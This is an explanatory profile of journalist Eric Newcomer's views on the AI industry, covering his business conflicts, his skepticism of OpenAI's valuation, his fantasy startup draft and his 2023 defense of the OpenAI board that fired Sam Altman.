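# Eric Newcomer's views on the AI industry, AI risk and AI safety

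## Who is Eric Newcomer, and which statements count as Newcomer's own?

Eric Newcomer is an American technology journalist who covers startups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Since October 2020 he has run a Substack newsletter, also named Newcomer. He later added a podcast and a series of conferences, the best known of which is the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco. His opinions on AI are of interest mainly because his readers and guests include many of the people who build and fund the technology. He is not an AI researcher or a safety campaigner himself.

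Four terms are common in arguments about AI danger. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or higher. A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe; the label is often hostile. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most efforts to slow it. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

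As late as September 2026, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, described existential risk as a former fringe obsession that had suddenly become everyone's topic (Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*). Newcomer's fullest statement on the subject, an essay defending the OpenAI board after it fired Sam Altman, came almost three years earlier.

### From city hall to the cap table

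Newcomer grew up in Macon, Georgia, and earned a philosophy degree from Harvard in 2012, according to Wikipedia's *Eric Newcomer*. He expected to cover politics, and his first full-time job was reporting on city hall for the Washington Examiner, which soon laid him off. In 2013 he turned down The Philadelphia Inquirer to become the first employee of The Information, a technology publication that Jessica Lessin was starting, which charged readers $400 a year. Owens writes in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business* that Newcomer credits Lessin with showing him how lucrative journalism for an affluent audience could be.

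Bloomberg hired him in late 2014 to cover startups, as Talking Biz News reported at the time, and he stayed for almost six years. His best-known story there included a video of Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, arguing with an Uber driver. The story contributed to Kalanick's resignation.

Newcomer left Bloomberg partly because editors kept asking him to tone down his opinions and offer "analysis" instead, which he took to mean "just safe opinions", he told Owens. In his newsletter's launch post, he promised, "I'm not going to hide my opinions in neutral sounding prose." He said he was writing for the industry itself: founders, their employees, their investors, "and the people who think they should be fired". He described himself as a contrarian who had been skeptical of Silicon Valley for years but now saw room for some optimism because press coverage was so negative. Five years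 later, he thought the coverage had become "too laudatory". Some of his positions are probably best read in light of how the rest of the technology press was covering the industry at the time.

### The podcast and the summit

The podcast began in August 2021 as Dead Cat. Tom Dotan, then a reporter at Insider, was co-host, and Katie Benner of The New York Times was a regular guest. The name comes from text messages made public in a shareholder lawsuit. The investor Marc Andreessen, who was coaching Mark Zuckerberg on how to keep control of Facebook, wrote that the cat was in the bag and the bag was in the river, and Zuckerberg asked whether that meant the cat was dead. In show notes collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Newcomer Pod*, Newcomer took this to mean that the tech industry had already won and that everyone else was "just left making sense of it".

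In March 2023 Newcomer relaunched the show under his surname, as a solo interview program. The first guest was Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who had just left OpenAI's board. Dotan had joined the Wall Street Journal by then. He came back to work for Newcomer in 2025, and he and the reporter Madeline Renbarger now co-host the show.

The summit started the same month because Newcomer was flying to San Francisco for his bachelor party and wanted a business reason for the trip. His friends Max Child and James Wilsterman, the founders of Volley, had an office in Hayes Valley, a neighborhood nicknamed Cerebral Valley for its many AI startups. Newcomer told Owens that within 40 minutes of texting people, he had signed up partners from two leading venture firms and the chief executive of Stability AI as speakers. The event took place on March 30, 2023, six weeks after he had the idea. Child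 and Wilsterman are still his partners in it.

The conference is designed for doing deals. Attendees have to apply, and Newcomer told Owens that the value of the conference lies in the quality of the people who attend. At the first one, Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, met Naveen Rao of the AI startup MosaicML, which Databricks later bought for $1.3 billion.

### Whose words are whose

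All of this is published under Newcomer's surname, but other people write a good deal of it. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 691 issues by late November 2026 and lists seven authors. In a signed essay of October 2025, *A Newcomer Baby & Reflections on Newcomer's Five Year Anniversary*, Newcomer wrote that he had promised readers his own beliefs and now had to work out how to keep that promise "when other people are writing under your last name". His answer was to take "real ownership" of everything the company publishes, even what he has not written or edited, though he added that he was still working it out. This makes him responsible as a publisher for his colleagues' work, but it doesn't make their opinions his.

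Newcomer's signed essays are the best evidence of what he thinks. In the anniversary essay, for example, he warns of "pretty frothy territory in AI" and a glut of "marketing-as-media publications", and both judgments count fully as his own.

Show notes, the written descriptions published with podcast episodes, are harder to attribute. Many are in the first person, and these count as Newcomer's own. In February 2022, the notes to an episode about Spotify and the market downturn included the sentence "I argue that I'm more worried about the effects of Tesla's stock falling" than about a slump in cryptocurrency. This gives Newcomer's position but not the reasoning behind it. Other notes are in the third person. Notes from autumn 2021, also preserved by MyPodcastData, include the statement that "Eric takes the techno-optimist point of view" on Facebook's plans for a virtual-reality metaverse.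 Yet a few months later, in first-person notes, Newcomer called the reporter Alex Heath far more bullish on virtual reality "than we have been". Newcomer may have changed his mind, or he may only have been the least doubtful person on a doubtful panel. Either way, a third-person label is not enough evidence to attribute a worldview to him.

Newcomer's remarks on the podcast Dead Cat are his own words, but he chooses them quickly. In *A chat with Eric Newcomer, the indie scoop machine*, an interview from about mid-2022, Sar transcribed an exchange from the podcast in which Newcomer argued that Substack would struggle to recruit writers if only its stars earned good money. When Sar pressed him, he restated the point more carefully and added, "Maybe I'm wrong. I don't spend that much time theorizing about platforms." He also told Sar that the podcast was a less refined product than the newsletter,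 where he put the views and "unarticulated reporting" that never reached his polished stories. The podcast therefore offers more evidence of what he believes than the newsletter does, but that evidence is less reliable.

Statements by Newcomer's guests don't count as his own. In the notes to an episode of *The Newcomer Podcast*, the investor Yoni Rechtman of Slow Ventures calls most venture capitalists "amoral financiers". The notes praise the conversation for going beyond the usual talking points, but that is promotion and doesn't commit Newcomer to Rechtman's view. Statements by guests at the summit aren't Newcomer's either, and he doesn't always conduct the interviews there. In 2023, Newton interviewed the director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder.

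Some statements belong to Newcomer's colleagues. Dotan's views have been on the record since Dead Cat. In notes from November 2021, "Tom" argues that unions at tech companies had caught on less than the press coverage suggested. Renbarger signs her own posts. In *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*, Renbarger (2026) wrote that each of the summit's new speakers was building a company "fundamentally changing how AI gets made and used". Jonathan Weber, the editor-at-large, ran the newsroom while Newcomer was on paternity leave in October 2025. The newsletter's pieces from those weeks on AI's effect on software companies and on Hollywood should not be quoted as Newcomer's opinion of either.

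Another reporter, Cain Hillier, holds a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to Reletter. The fellowship may well affect how much the newsletter writes about AI, but it isn't evidence of Newcomer's own views.

### Money and conflicts of interest

At first the newsletter relied on subscriptions. Newcomer told Sar that he had more than 1,900 subscribers paying $150 a year, and that Substack and the payment company Stripe took about 13% of that revenue. This left him roughly $250,000 a year.

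The business grew through events. In a fourth-anniversary essay, Newcomer reported 2023 revenue of $1.6 million and net income of $712,000, and forecast more than $2 million in revenue and more than $1 million in profit for 2024. Owens said that at least three quarters of the 2024 revenue came from events. For 2025, Newcomer expected more than $3 million in revenue and about $1 million in profit, with some 2,700 paying subscribers and over 100,000 free ones. At around $200 each, paying subscribers would bring in about $540,000, less than a fifth of the total revenue.

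Most of the rest has to come from sponsors and ticket buyers. In 2024 a venture capitalist paid $1,600 to attend the summit and a founder paid $150. Newcomer has sold a package of six podcast ads for about $100,000. Oracle, Samsung and HP have been major sponsors, as have venture firms including Kleiner Perkins, Index Ventures and Oak HC/FT, which host dinners around the events. None of the sponsors he listed in the 2025 essay is a frontier lab, but the labs do supply speakers. Renbarger's October 2026 post listed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first among the main-stage speakers for that year's summit.

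Newcomer also owns small stakes in four startups. Two of them, Protege and Concourse, belong to friends. The others are Substack, which distributes his newsletter, and Volley, his summit partners' company.

The company's newest commercial tie is a ranking of the hundred most promising private AI companies, which it and the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners unveiled on the summit stage on November 12, 2026. The list replaced the Cloud 100, which Bessemer had published since 2016, according to Buchanan's *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (2026). The introduction to Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) says that the ranking considered revenue, valuation and market share together with "less tangible criteria such as people and culture", and that Bessemer helped to check the figures. Anthropic, which went public the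 following week, came first at a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI came second at $852 billion. The list tags companies whose leaders have attended the summit, but the introduction says this had no effect on rank. Even if that is right, a news organization has joined an investor in ranking the companies it reports on, and presented the results at a conference that depends on those companies attending.

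The likely bias is toward the industry as a whole. The summit could lose speakers over harsh coverage of a lab, or sponsors over harsh coverage of a venture firm. An event about AI startups also does well while people are excited about them. Newcomer more or less conceded this last point in 2025, when he listed the AI boom among his company's tailwinds and asked, in effect, what better place there was to build a business, whether or not it was a bubble.

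He has been unusually open about most of this. In 2024 he called the newsletter "expressly pro-capitalism, pro-tech" and said it aspired to offer criticism only a friend can give. In May 2025 he said that running a business had made his product a little more optimistic and "less judging" (Roush (2025), in *Tech journalist Newcomer on being an entrepreneur*). He defends his sponsorships by saying that he hosts dinners with so many venture funds that readers can believe he isn't "so indebted to any particular firm". That is a fair answer to the suspicion that he favors Kleiner Perkins over Greylock, but it does little to address any bias toward venture capital in general, since every extra sponsor comes from the same industry.

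His published work is a better defense. In the six months before the 2025 essay, the newsletter criticized Benchmark, a firm he says he admires, revealed Andreessen Horowitz's returns, and ran an essay attacking a partner at Sequoia. All three firms are among the most powerful investors in Silicon Valley. In the interview with Sar, he raised the danger of pandering to his readers and said he didn't think he did it, because he had enough subscribers to lose a few. But subscriptions were still his business model then, and losing a few large sponsors would hurt more than losing a few readers.

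Newcomer set out his sponsors and investments together in an anniversary essay, introducing conflicts of interest as something he had "been meaning to talk about". Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says so at the top of the column on existential risk and links to a longer disclosure. Newton can state his conflict in a sentence because it involves one company, while Newcomer's conflicts extend across most of the industry he covers. Readers therefore have reason to keep them in mind in each article, giving Newcomer's praise of AI companies and their backers somewhat less weight and his criticism of them somewhat more.

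## How does Newcomer separate hype from substance in AI?

In early 2023, Newcomer ran a report headlined "Two AI Startups Without Revenue Look to Raise at Unicorn Valuations". A unicorn is a private startup worth at least $1 billion, so the story was about the gap between what investors would pay and what customers were paying. Eric Newcomer has returned to that gap many times since. He tends to judge the usefulness of AI separately from the price of AI companies, and he has been more optimistic about the usefulness.

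In *Thinking Through the AI Hype*, published in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Newcomer writes that hype is the only evidence of usefulness most people get for some young technologies. He had put on a cleanroom suit to look at quantum computers, but still "just had to decide whether to believe investors and researchers". Early self-driving cars were more tangible, though the humans on board kept intervening. People could see something of the blockchain and the metaverse, while evangelists promised that the real magic would come later. The iPhone was at the opposite end from quantum computers, because he found it useful every day. He put AI in "a weird space between tangible and imagined", because anyone could try it but there was "an insanely speculative conversation on top of it".

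AI also broke the usual pattern, in which the people selling a technology hype it and its opponents dismiss it. Critics were warning that AI would doom humanity, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling his own product flawed and limited. Discounting the seller's claims doesn't help much here. Newcomer turned to his own experience with ChatGPT instead of trying to settle who was right.

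Newcomer agreed with a New York Times columnist that GPT-4 was a good thesaurus and a capable thought partner, and added that it could suggest sources for a story. But it hadn't really changed how he did his job. When he was tired, he sometimes asked it to write for him, and got text that looked like a post but wasn't coherent. In a long role-playing game, it forgot what he had told it and made things up to fill the gaps. He said none of this made him pessimistic. He was more worried that he wasn't technical enough to try the newest open-source projects.

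This is a sensible test, and Newcomer had reason to want one. In late 2021 a startup called Gather, which had raised $50 million for an animated virtual office, impressed him so much that he wrote a story about it, but he never went back to the product. Personal use only shows how well a product works at the time, though. The forgetting he complained about came from a limit on how much text a model could consider at once, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told him that Cohere was about to double its own limit. Gomez had already built himself an agent that could order hand soap with his credit card.

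For anything further off, Newcomer had to rely on what companies told investors. He had obtained a fundraising deck in which Anthropic predicted that within three years its AI could be a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world". He called the examples in the deck "believable". That may have been a good call, but he once again had to decide whether to trust people who were raising money.

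### The startup draft

Every autumn since 2023, Newcomer and his summit partners, Max Child and James Wilsterman, have drafted AI startups the way fans draft players in fantasy football. *The Artificial Intelligence Startup Draft* (2023) sets out the rules. A company must have raised more than $100 million and have generative AI at its core. The rules exclude chipmakers, robotics firms and a few other groups. The person whose team has the highest total valuation on November 1, 2028 wins.

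Newcomer assumed that everyone would want OpenAI, so he insisted on an auction for the first pick. He won by agreeing to have $75 billion deducted from his final score, when OpenAI was reportedly valued at $80 billion to $90 billion. One co-host called it a "bad pick" because so few companies become worth hundreds of billions. Newcomer replied that OpenAI was sure to raise more money, and that Microsoft's investment would help push up the valuation because OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's services. His second choice was Inflection, partly because a big technology company might buy it if all else failed. These arguments are about how deals get done, so they would apply even to a company with a mediocre model.

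The first picks come from Newcomer's *The AI Startup Fantasy Draft*, the post on the 2024 update. The later rosters and values come from *Inside the AI Gold Rush (One Year Later)* (2025).

| Drafter | Picks in 2023 | Team after the October 2025 draft | Value before the 2025 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | OpenAI, Inflection, Character.AI, Glean, Mistral AI | OpenAI, Glean, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Safe Superintelligence, Harvey, Cognition, Vercel, Synthesia | About $510 billion, after the handicap |
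| Child | Databricks, Pinecone, Cohere, Modular, Imbue | Databricks, Cohere, Sierra, Cursor, Reflection AI, Lovable, Fal, World Labs, Sesame | About $150 billion |
| Wilsterman | Hugging Face, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Replit, Adept | Anthropic, Replit, xAI, Runway, ElevenLabs, Poolside, Mercor, Thinking Machines Lab, Suno | About $400 billion |

Newcomer's lead in 2025 came mostly from OpenAI, by then worth about $500 billion, but he has probably lost that lead since. Wilsterman took Anthropic with the fourth pick of 2023. It finished its first day on the stock market in November 2026 worth $1.76 trillion, counting all the shares that could be issued, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's IPO Aloft*. That is more than twice OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in Newcomer's own AI 100 ranking, even before the handicap is subtracted.

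The 2023 episode also gives a rare chance to check the private talk that Newcomer's reporting depends on. When a co-host asked what venture capitalists were saying privately, Newcomer answered that many firms were talking down bets on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic build. The firms thought these companies were expensive and speculative, and that open-source rivals would soon catch up. They were bullish about nearly everything else in AI. They were badly wrong about which companies would gain the most value, and Newcomer did well to ignore them. Another investor's advice looks better in hindsight. Newcomer consulted this investor just before the draft, and the investor left Pinecone, a database company, off a list of five favorites. Child picked it anyway but no longer had it by 2025.

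The draft has an obvious flaw as a guide to substance, which the players admit: they count only a company's final size and ignore the price an investor would have paid, so it makes sense to choose companies that are already expensive. When Child took the coding startup Cursor in 2025, Newcomer objected that it "couldn't be hotter than it is". The reply was that taking the most valuable company available had worked two years running. Newcomer then picked Cognition, a Cursor rival, for its momentum, and Vercel largely because its chief executive had impressed him so much. He also joked that Harvey, a legal AI company on his team, would get a little boost from appearing at his summit.

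### The bear case on OpenAI

In October 2024, just after OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, Newcomer argued in *The Bear Case for OpenAI at $157 Billion* that the new investors were making a mistake. A bear case is an investor's term for the argument that a company is worth less than its price. He admitted that after a decade of covering startups he found stories about crazy investors "a bit tired", and that he had been bullish on OpenAI less than a year earlier, when he accepted the $75 billion handicap.

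He began with the argument for the valuation, which he had heard from Brad Gerstner, an investor in the round. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, including $2.7 billion from ChatGPT, and forecast $11.6 billion for 2025. The $157 billion valuation was therefore 13.5 times the forecast revenue for 2025, compared with about 13 times for Facebook when it went public. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users, double one estimate of Google's audience when it went public. Newcomer conceded that the multiple was "not exactly crazy".

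His case against the investment started with OpenAI's losses, under the heading "A Money Losing Machine". He had reported on Uber's losses year after year at Bloomberg, and he knew that such companies could fail or become profitable. WeWork and the scooter company Bird burned through their cash and proved the skeptics right, while Uber eventually made a profit. He asked which of them OpenAI resembled. He doubted the company and its price, but not the technology. A week later he discussed the column in a podcast episode titled *Bullish on AI, Bullish on Self-Driving, But Apprehensive About OpenAI & Tesla*, and wrote in the notes that he had "stuck [his] neck out".

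The talk show TBPN (2025) announced on April 1, 2025 that OpenAI's valuation had reached $300 billion. Newcomer still held to the bear case on his podcast at that valuation, while Renbarger was more optimistic.

So far the premise has held up better than the conclusion. OpenAI did keep losing money. In 2025 it expected to burn about $9 billion on sales of $13 billion, according to *The Bear Case for OpenAI*, by the blogger daveshap (2025). But those sales were already above the forecast Gerstner had relied on. By April 2026 revenue was running at roughly $30 billion a year, if the figure in Shortform (2026), a summary of a podcast by technology investors, is right. Revenue had grown about eightfold since Newcomer's bear case, while the valuation had grown about fivefold, to $852 billion in November 2026. OpenAI's price therefore fell from 42 times its current revenue to about 28 times. An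 investor who ignored Newcomer's advice would have made several times their money on paper, and the growth in sales would more than justify that gain.

"On paper" matters here because OpenAI was still a private company in November 2026, so its shareholders couldn't sell on an exchange. Some people close to the industry still make a version of Newcomer's argument. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Andrew Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, was urging former colleagues to sell shares whenever the company let them. Ho feared that competition from cheap models would force the labs to spend faster and faster without revenue ever catching up. If that happens, Newcomer will have been early rather than wrong about the business, though being early is expensive for an investor.

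The bear case for OpenAI also looks stronger when the company is compared with Anthropic, which has overtaken it. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving*, a roundup in the newsletter, reported that more businesses were now using Anthropic than OpenAI, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Newcomer discussed this lead as a guest on The Tech Report's *This OpenAI's 'doom scenario'*, an episode about what could go wrong for OpenAI as it heads to the stock market. The episode's description opens with a quotation, presumably his, about a worry that stock indexes would admit the AI companies too quickly, "before anyone has really done an independent assessment". Index funds have to buy the stocks in their index, so ordinary savers would end up owning shares whose price no one had independently assessed.

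He hasn't gone as far as the industry's harshest critics. In June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron argued on the podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately hiding the true cost of their products behind subscription prices. Newcomer pushed back throughout, according to the notes to *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Is it a bubble?

Newcomer's fullest comments on a possible bubble come from the October 2025 draft episode, where he told his co-hosts, "I think this thing's still got juice." He had been talking to skeptical investors who had sensibly held back at the market's peak in 2021, and they thought the boom was still going strong. He also pointed to large layoffs at Amazon as a hint of how much paid work AI might take over, though nobody on the show could say whether AI had caused them.

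One of the co-hosts argued that people who really thought the top was near would be selling their shares or sitting out the next funding round, and hardly anyone was. Investors' behavior is better evidence than talk, but it can't rule out a bubble, since investors keep buying in a real one until shortly before it bursts. Newcomer was less sure than his slogan suggests. He said he didn't know how far along the boom was, and noted that people often start warning of a bubble when prices are still lower than they will be after the crash.

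Newcomer said he preferred AI to cryptocurrency, which he found more "cult like", because many AI founders were selling useful products to reasonable customers and had no need to cheer for the whole industry. He thought hype spread when one product succeeded and an industry "desperate to see more" assumed that the success would carry over. Coding assistants worked, for example, so everyone promised agents for every other kind of job. The following month, he and his partners asked more than 300 founders and investors at the summit which billion-dollar AI startup they would bet against, and built an episode, *Which $Billion AI Startup Would You Short?* (2025), around the answers.

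Revenue, funding rounds, customer demand and insiders' private opinions are reasonable evidence of what a company will be worth, but much weaker evidence of what a model can do. In the same draft episode, Child described photographing about 100 pomegranate seeds on a plate. ChatGPT counted 76, and then 82 when he corrected it. Around the same time, he read that AI had reached gold-medal level at the Math Olympiad, and nobody could have worked out either result from OpenAI's sales.

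This kind of evidence is still weaker for judging danger. Customers will pay for a useful model whether or not it could also help someone build a weapon. Share prices may reflect the risk of lawsuits or regulation, but they can't reflect the risk of human extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from betting on it. Readers therefore can't infer how likely Newcomer thinks a catastrophe is from his view that AI stocks have further to rise or that OpenAI is overpriced.

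### The summit week of November 2026

The 2026 summit took place on November 12, in a terrible week for AI stocks. The day before, *The AI industry's week from hell* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) warned that the industry could "scarcely afford another setback". Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips and had recently lost its founder, Jensen Huang, as chief executive, lost $573 billion of market value that week. It was the largest weekly loss on record for any company, according to *AI: Nvidia Reigns On* (Parekh, 2026).

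The newsletter's account of the week had a title beginning "Nvidia Crises, Anthropic IPO & Off-the-Charts Demand". Newcomer may not have written the headline, but he has often drawn the same contrast between a falling share price and strong demand.

The following week's news fit the headline. Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion beat expectations. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range, and they closed their first day at $97.17. Parekh reported that the company raised $93.5 billion in the largest stock market debut ever.

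Demand is probably a better sign of substance than either share price, but the two are linked. Anthropic went into its listing with nearly $900 billion in contracts for computing power, and a company can only sign contracts on that scale if investors keep funding it. So investors are funding some of the demand for Nvidia's chips. Newcomer noticed the same loop in 2023, when he counted Microsoft's spending on OpenAI as a reason to draft the company.

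## Why did Newcomer defend the OpenAI board in November 2023?

In November 2023, Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* defended the directors who had just fired Sam Altman as chief executive, when nearly everyone in Silicon Valley who spoke up publicly wanted him back. His main reason was that OpenAI had asked the public to trust it because a nonprofit board was in charge, and that board no longer trusted Altman.

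### The firing

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman and said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned. By Monday afternoon, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs and more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. On Tuesday, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back.

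Newcomer had seen Altman two days before the firing, at the speaker dinner for his Cerebral Valley summit. D'Angelo had dropped out of the summit at the last minute. Newcomer wrote his first post on the flight home and followed it with the essay over the weekend.

### The argument

OpenAI's directors had a duty to a public mission, whereas most startup boards look after the shareholders' money. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, benefits everyone. Newcomer pointed out that Altman had regularly used this arrangement to promote and defend the company. Altman had told Congress, "We are governed by a nonprofit." Newcomer argued that if the board had protected OpenAI's reputation, people should expect it to use its power when it thought something was wrong, even if that frustrated investors.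 On this view, the anger of Microsoft and the shareholders was not evidence that the board had made a mistake.

Newcomer's sources told him that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and felt they couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive they couldn't believe. He doubted the board was relying on "any one single skeleton" and suspected the decision had been "stewing for a while". Three other directors had left that year, which gave the remaining ones more voting power.

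He then listed three earlier breaks. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start their own company, Altman had left the startup accelerator Y Combinator on worse terms than the public knew, and Elon Musk had fallen out with Altman over OpenAI. Newcomer wrote that the directors were not the first to question Altman's integrity, but had "just done so in public".

Newcomer devoted one sentence of the essay to existential risk, writing that its possibility made any breakdown in trust more dangerous. He attributed the worry to Sutskever, who "seems genuinely concerned". He didn't say how likely a catastrophe was, when it might come or whether he expected one himself, and his argument doesn't depend on those details. Even a small chance of such a disaster is a good reason to want a trustworthy person in charge, and a nonprofit board that can't believe its chief executive has a serious problem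 whatever the company makes. The essay is therefore weak evidence that Newcomer himself feared extinction.

Newcomer conceded that the directors had "bungled the public communication" and hadn't given specific grievances, and that Altman was a talented recruiter whom many employees adored. He also acknowledged that Altman might start a new company and take the staff with him, which would leave the board with "a decimated nonprofit" and Altman with more unilateral power over AI than before. Newcomer thought this could be a major setback for unusual ways of controlling AI companies, and hoped it wouldn't happen.

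Newcomer asked for time. He wrote that nobody knew enough to hurry the board, and that people should spend longer than a weekend thinking about who ought to lead them to AGI. But the essay is less neutral than its title. In the last line, he asks for time so that the board and Altman's critics can explain how OpenAI might continue "without putting Altman back in charge". If he had only wanted more facts, he would have left open the possibility that they would favor Altman.

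Newcomer expected the essay to make him unpopular in much of Silicon Valley, the audience he writes for. The investor Ron Conway had already compared the firing to Apple's treatment of Steve Jobs in 1985.

Some readers outside that circle admired the essay. Pixel Envy's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, a blog post named after it, called it the most careful interpretation of the weekend's events that its author had read. In a post with the same title that Monday, the technologist Ben Werdmuller recommended it as a "nuanced, intelligent take", though he granted that the board had acted unstrategically (Werdmuller, 2023).

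Casey Newton was harder on the directors in his Platformer column that day. He agreed that their job was to put safe development ahead of money, and he saw an obvious conflict between OpenAI's mission and Altman's efforts to fund a chip company. But he thought they had "overplayed" their hand and failed OpenAI as an institution. ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to the staff, so the board was never going to win. Newton's objection is better than the talk of coups because he accepts that the board had the right to act but doubts that it had the power to do so. More time would have helped only if the employees had stayed. Once nearly all of them were threatening to leave, each day of delay increased the risk of the empty nonprofit that Newcomer feared.

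### Do the three breaks show a pattern?

Newcomer asked what, or who, had worried Anthropic's founders so much that they left OpenAI, and wrote that Altman was "certainly at the center of that decision". The public evidence for this was thin at the time. Andy Matuschak's note *Anthropic AI* includes an early press report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. It also quotes a 2022 interview in which co-founder Daniela Amodei said the group had wanted to make a "focused kind of research bet". The founders could have left over strategy without thinking that Altman was dishonest.

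Her brother Dario Amodei has since come much closer to saying what Newcomer guessed. He said he left because he lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, The Decoder reported. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). He also named Altman in a Slack post that called OpenAI "mendacious" and described "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima.

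Altman wasn't the only cause of the split, though. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, which The Decoder summarizes, friction between Amodei and Brockman played a large role. Amodei also felt that colleagues were denying him recognition and leaving him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. He now runs OpenAI's main rival, so he has an interest in how people remember the split. The episode supports Newcomer's claim that senior people had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership before the board did, but "certainly" was too strong.

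Newcomer knew the Y Combinator story best because he had reported much of it himself. In June 2021 he traced how Altman went from president to chairman to adviser to having no role, with hardly any press coverage. One clue was a January 2020 edit to Altman's Wikipedia page. Newcomer searched for the editor's username, found an Instagram account that seemed to belong to Y Combinator's director of communications, and emailed her. She confirmed that she had made the change and said there had been "every intention" of making Altman an adviser, but the plan never moved forward. On the day OpenAI's board fired Altman, Newcomer added that, according to a source, Y Combinator had asked him to leave because he was "too absentee".

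The essay compared Altman's conduct at OpenAI with his conduct at Y Combinator. At Y Combinator, he had been distracted by OpenAI, invested aggressively alongside the accelerator and tried to expand into China. At OpenAI, he was reportedly discussing a hardware company with the designer Jony Ive and raising billions for a chip venture. Newcomer saw in both cases "an almost insatiable appetite to increase his own power and influence".

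Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder who had picked Altman as his successor, later disputed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces Graham's 2024 statement on the matter. Graham wrote that when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. In April 2026 Graham again denied that Y Combinator had removed Altman because its partners distrusted him. He recalled talking, after Altman resigned, with a partner who had been unhappy under Altman. Altman had said that all the partners were happy, so Graham told this partner that Altman was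 "either out of touch or lying to us". But Graham added that every president of the firm tends to say the partners are happy.

Graham isn't a neutral witness. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, heard from an unnamed source that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth more than $5 billion. He also noticed that Graham had posted repeatedly on the subject without saying that Altman was honest.

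Even so, Graham and Newcomer's source both say that Altman couldn't do two jobs at once. They disagree about whether Y Combinator told him to leave or to choose between the jobs, but neither gives dishonesty as the reason. The episode fits Newcomer's picture of a man who takes on too much and accumulates influence, but it is weak evidence for the OpenAI board's accusation that Altman lacked candor.

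The break with Musk, which gets one sentence in the essay, is the weakest of the three. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and had once suggested that it might pass to his children. Sutskever, who was hardly an ally of Altman's by then, said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Both men wanted to run OpenAI, and their falling-out doesn't help much in deciding whether either of them was honest.

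### The outside review and the sworn testimony

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing, that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and that the board acted within its broad discretion. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, O'Brien and Hadero reported. This evidence supports Newcomer's account of the board's motives and its right to act.

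The review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The old board had rushed, had given key stakeholders no warning, and had fired Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to answer its concerns. The board's haste is awkward for Newcomer's essay, which defended the directors by asking the public to slow down.

WilmerHale concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the firing. Newcomer hadn't said they did, only that the stakes made the loss of trust worse, so the finding doesn't contradict his essay. It does count against reading the essay as the story of a safety-minded board stopping a reckless chief executive.

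The review has its own limits, since a committee of the new board oversaw it and OpenAI published only a summary. In response, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

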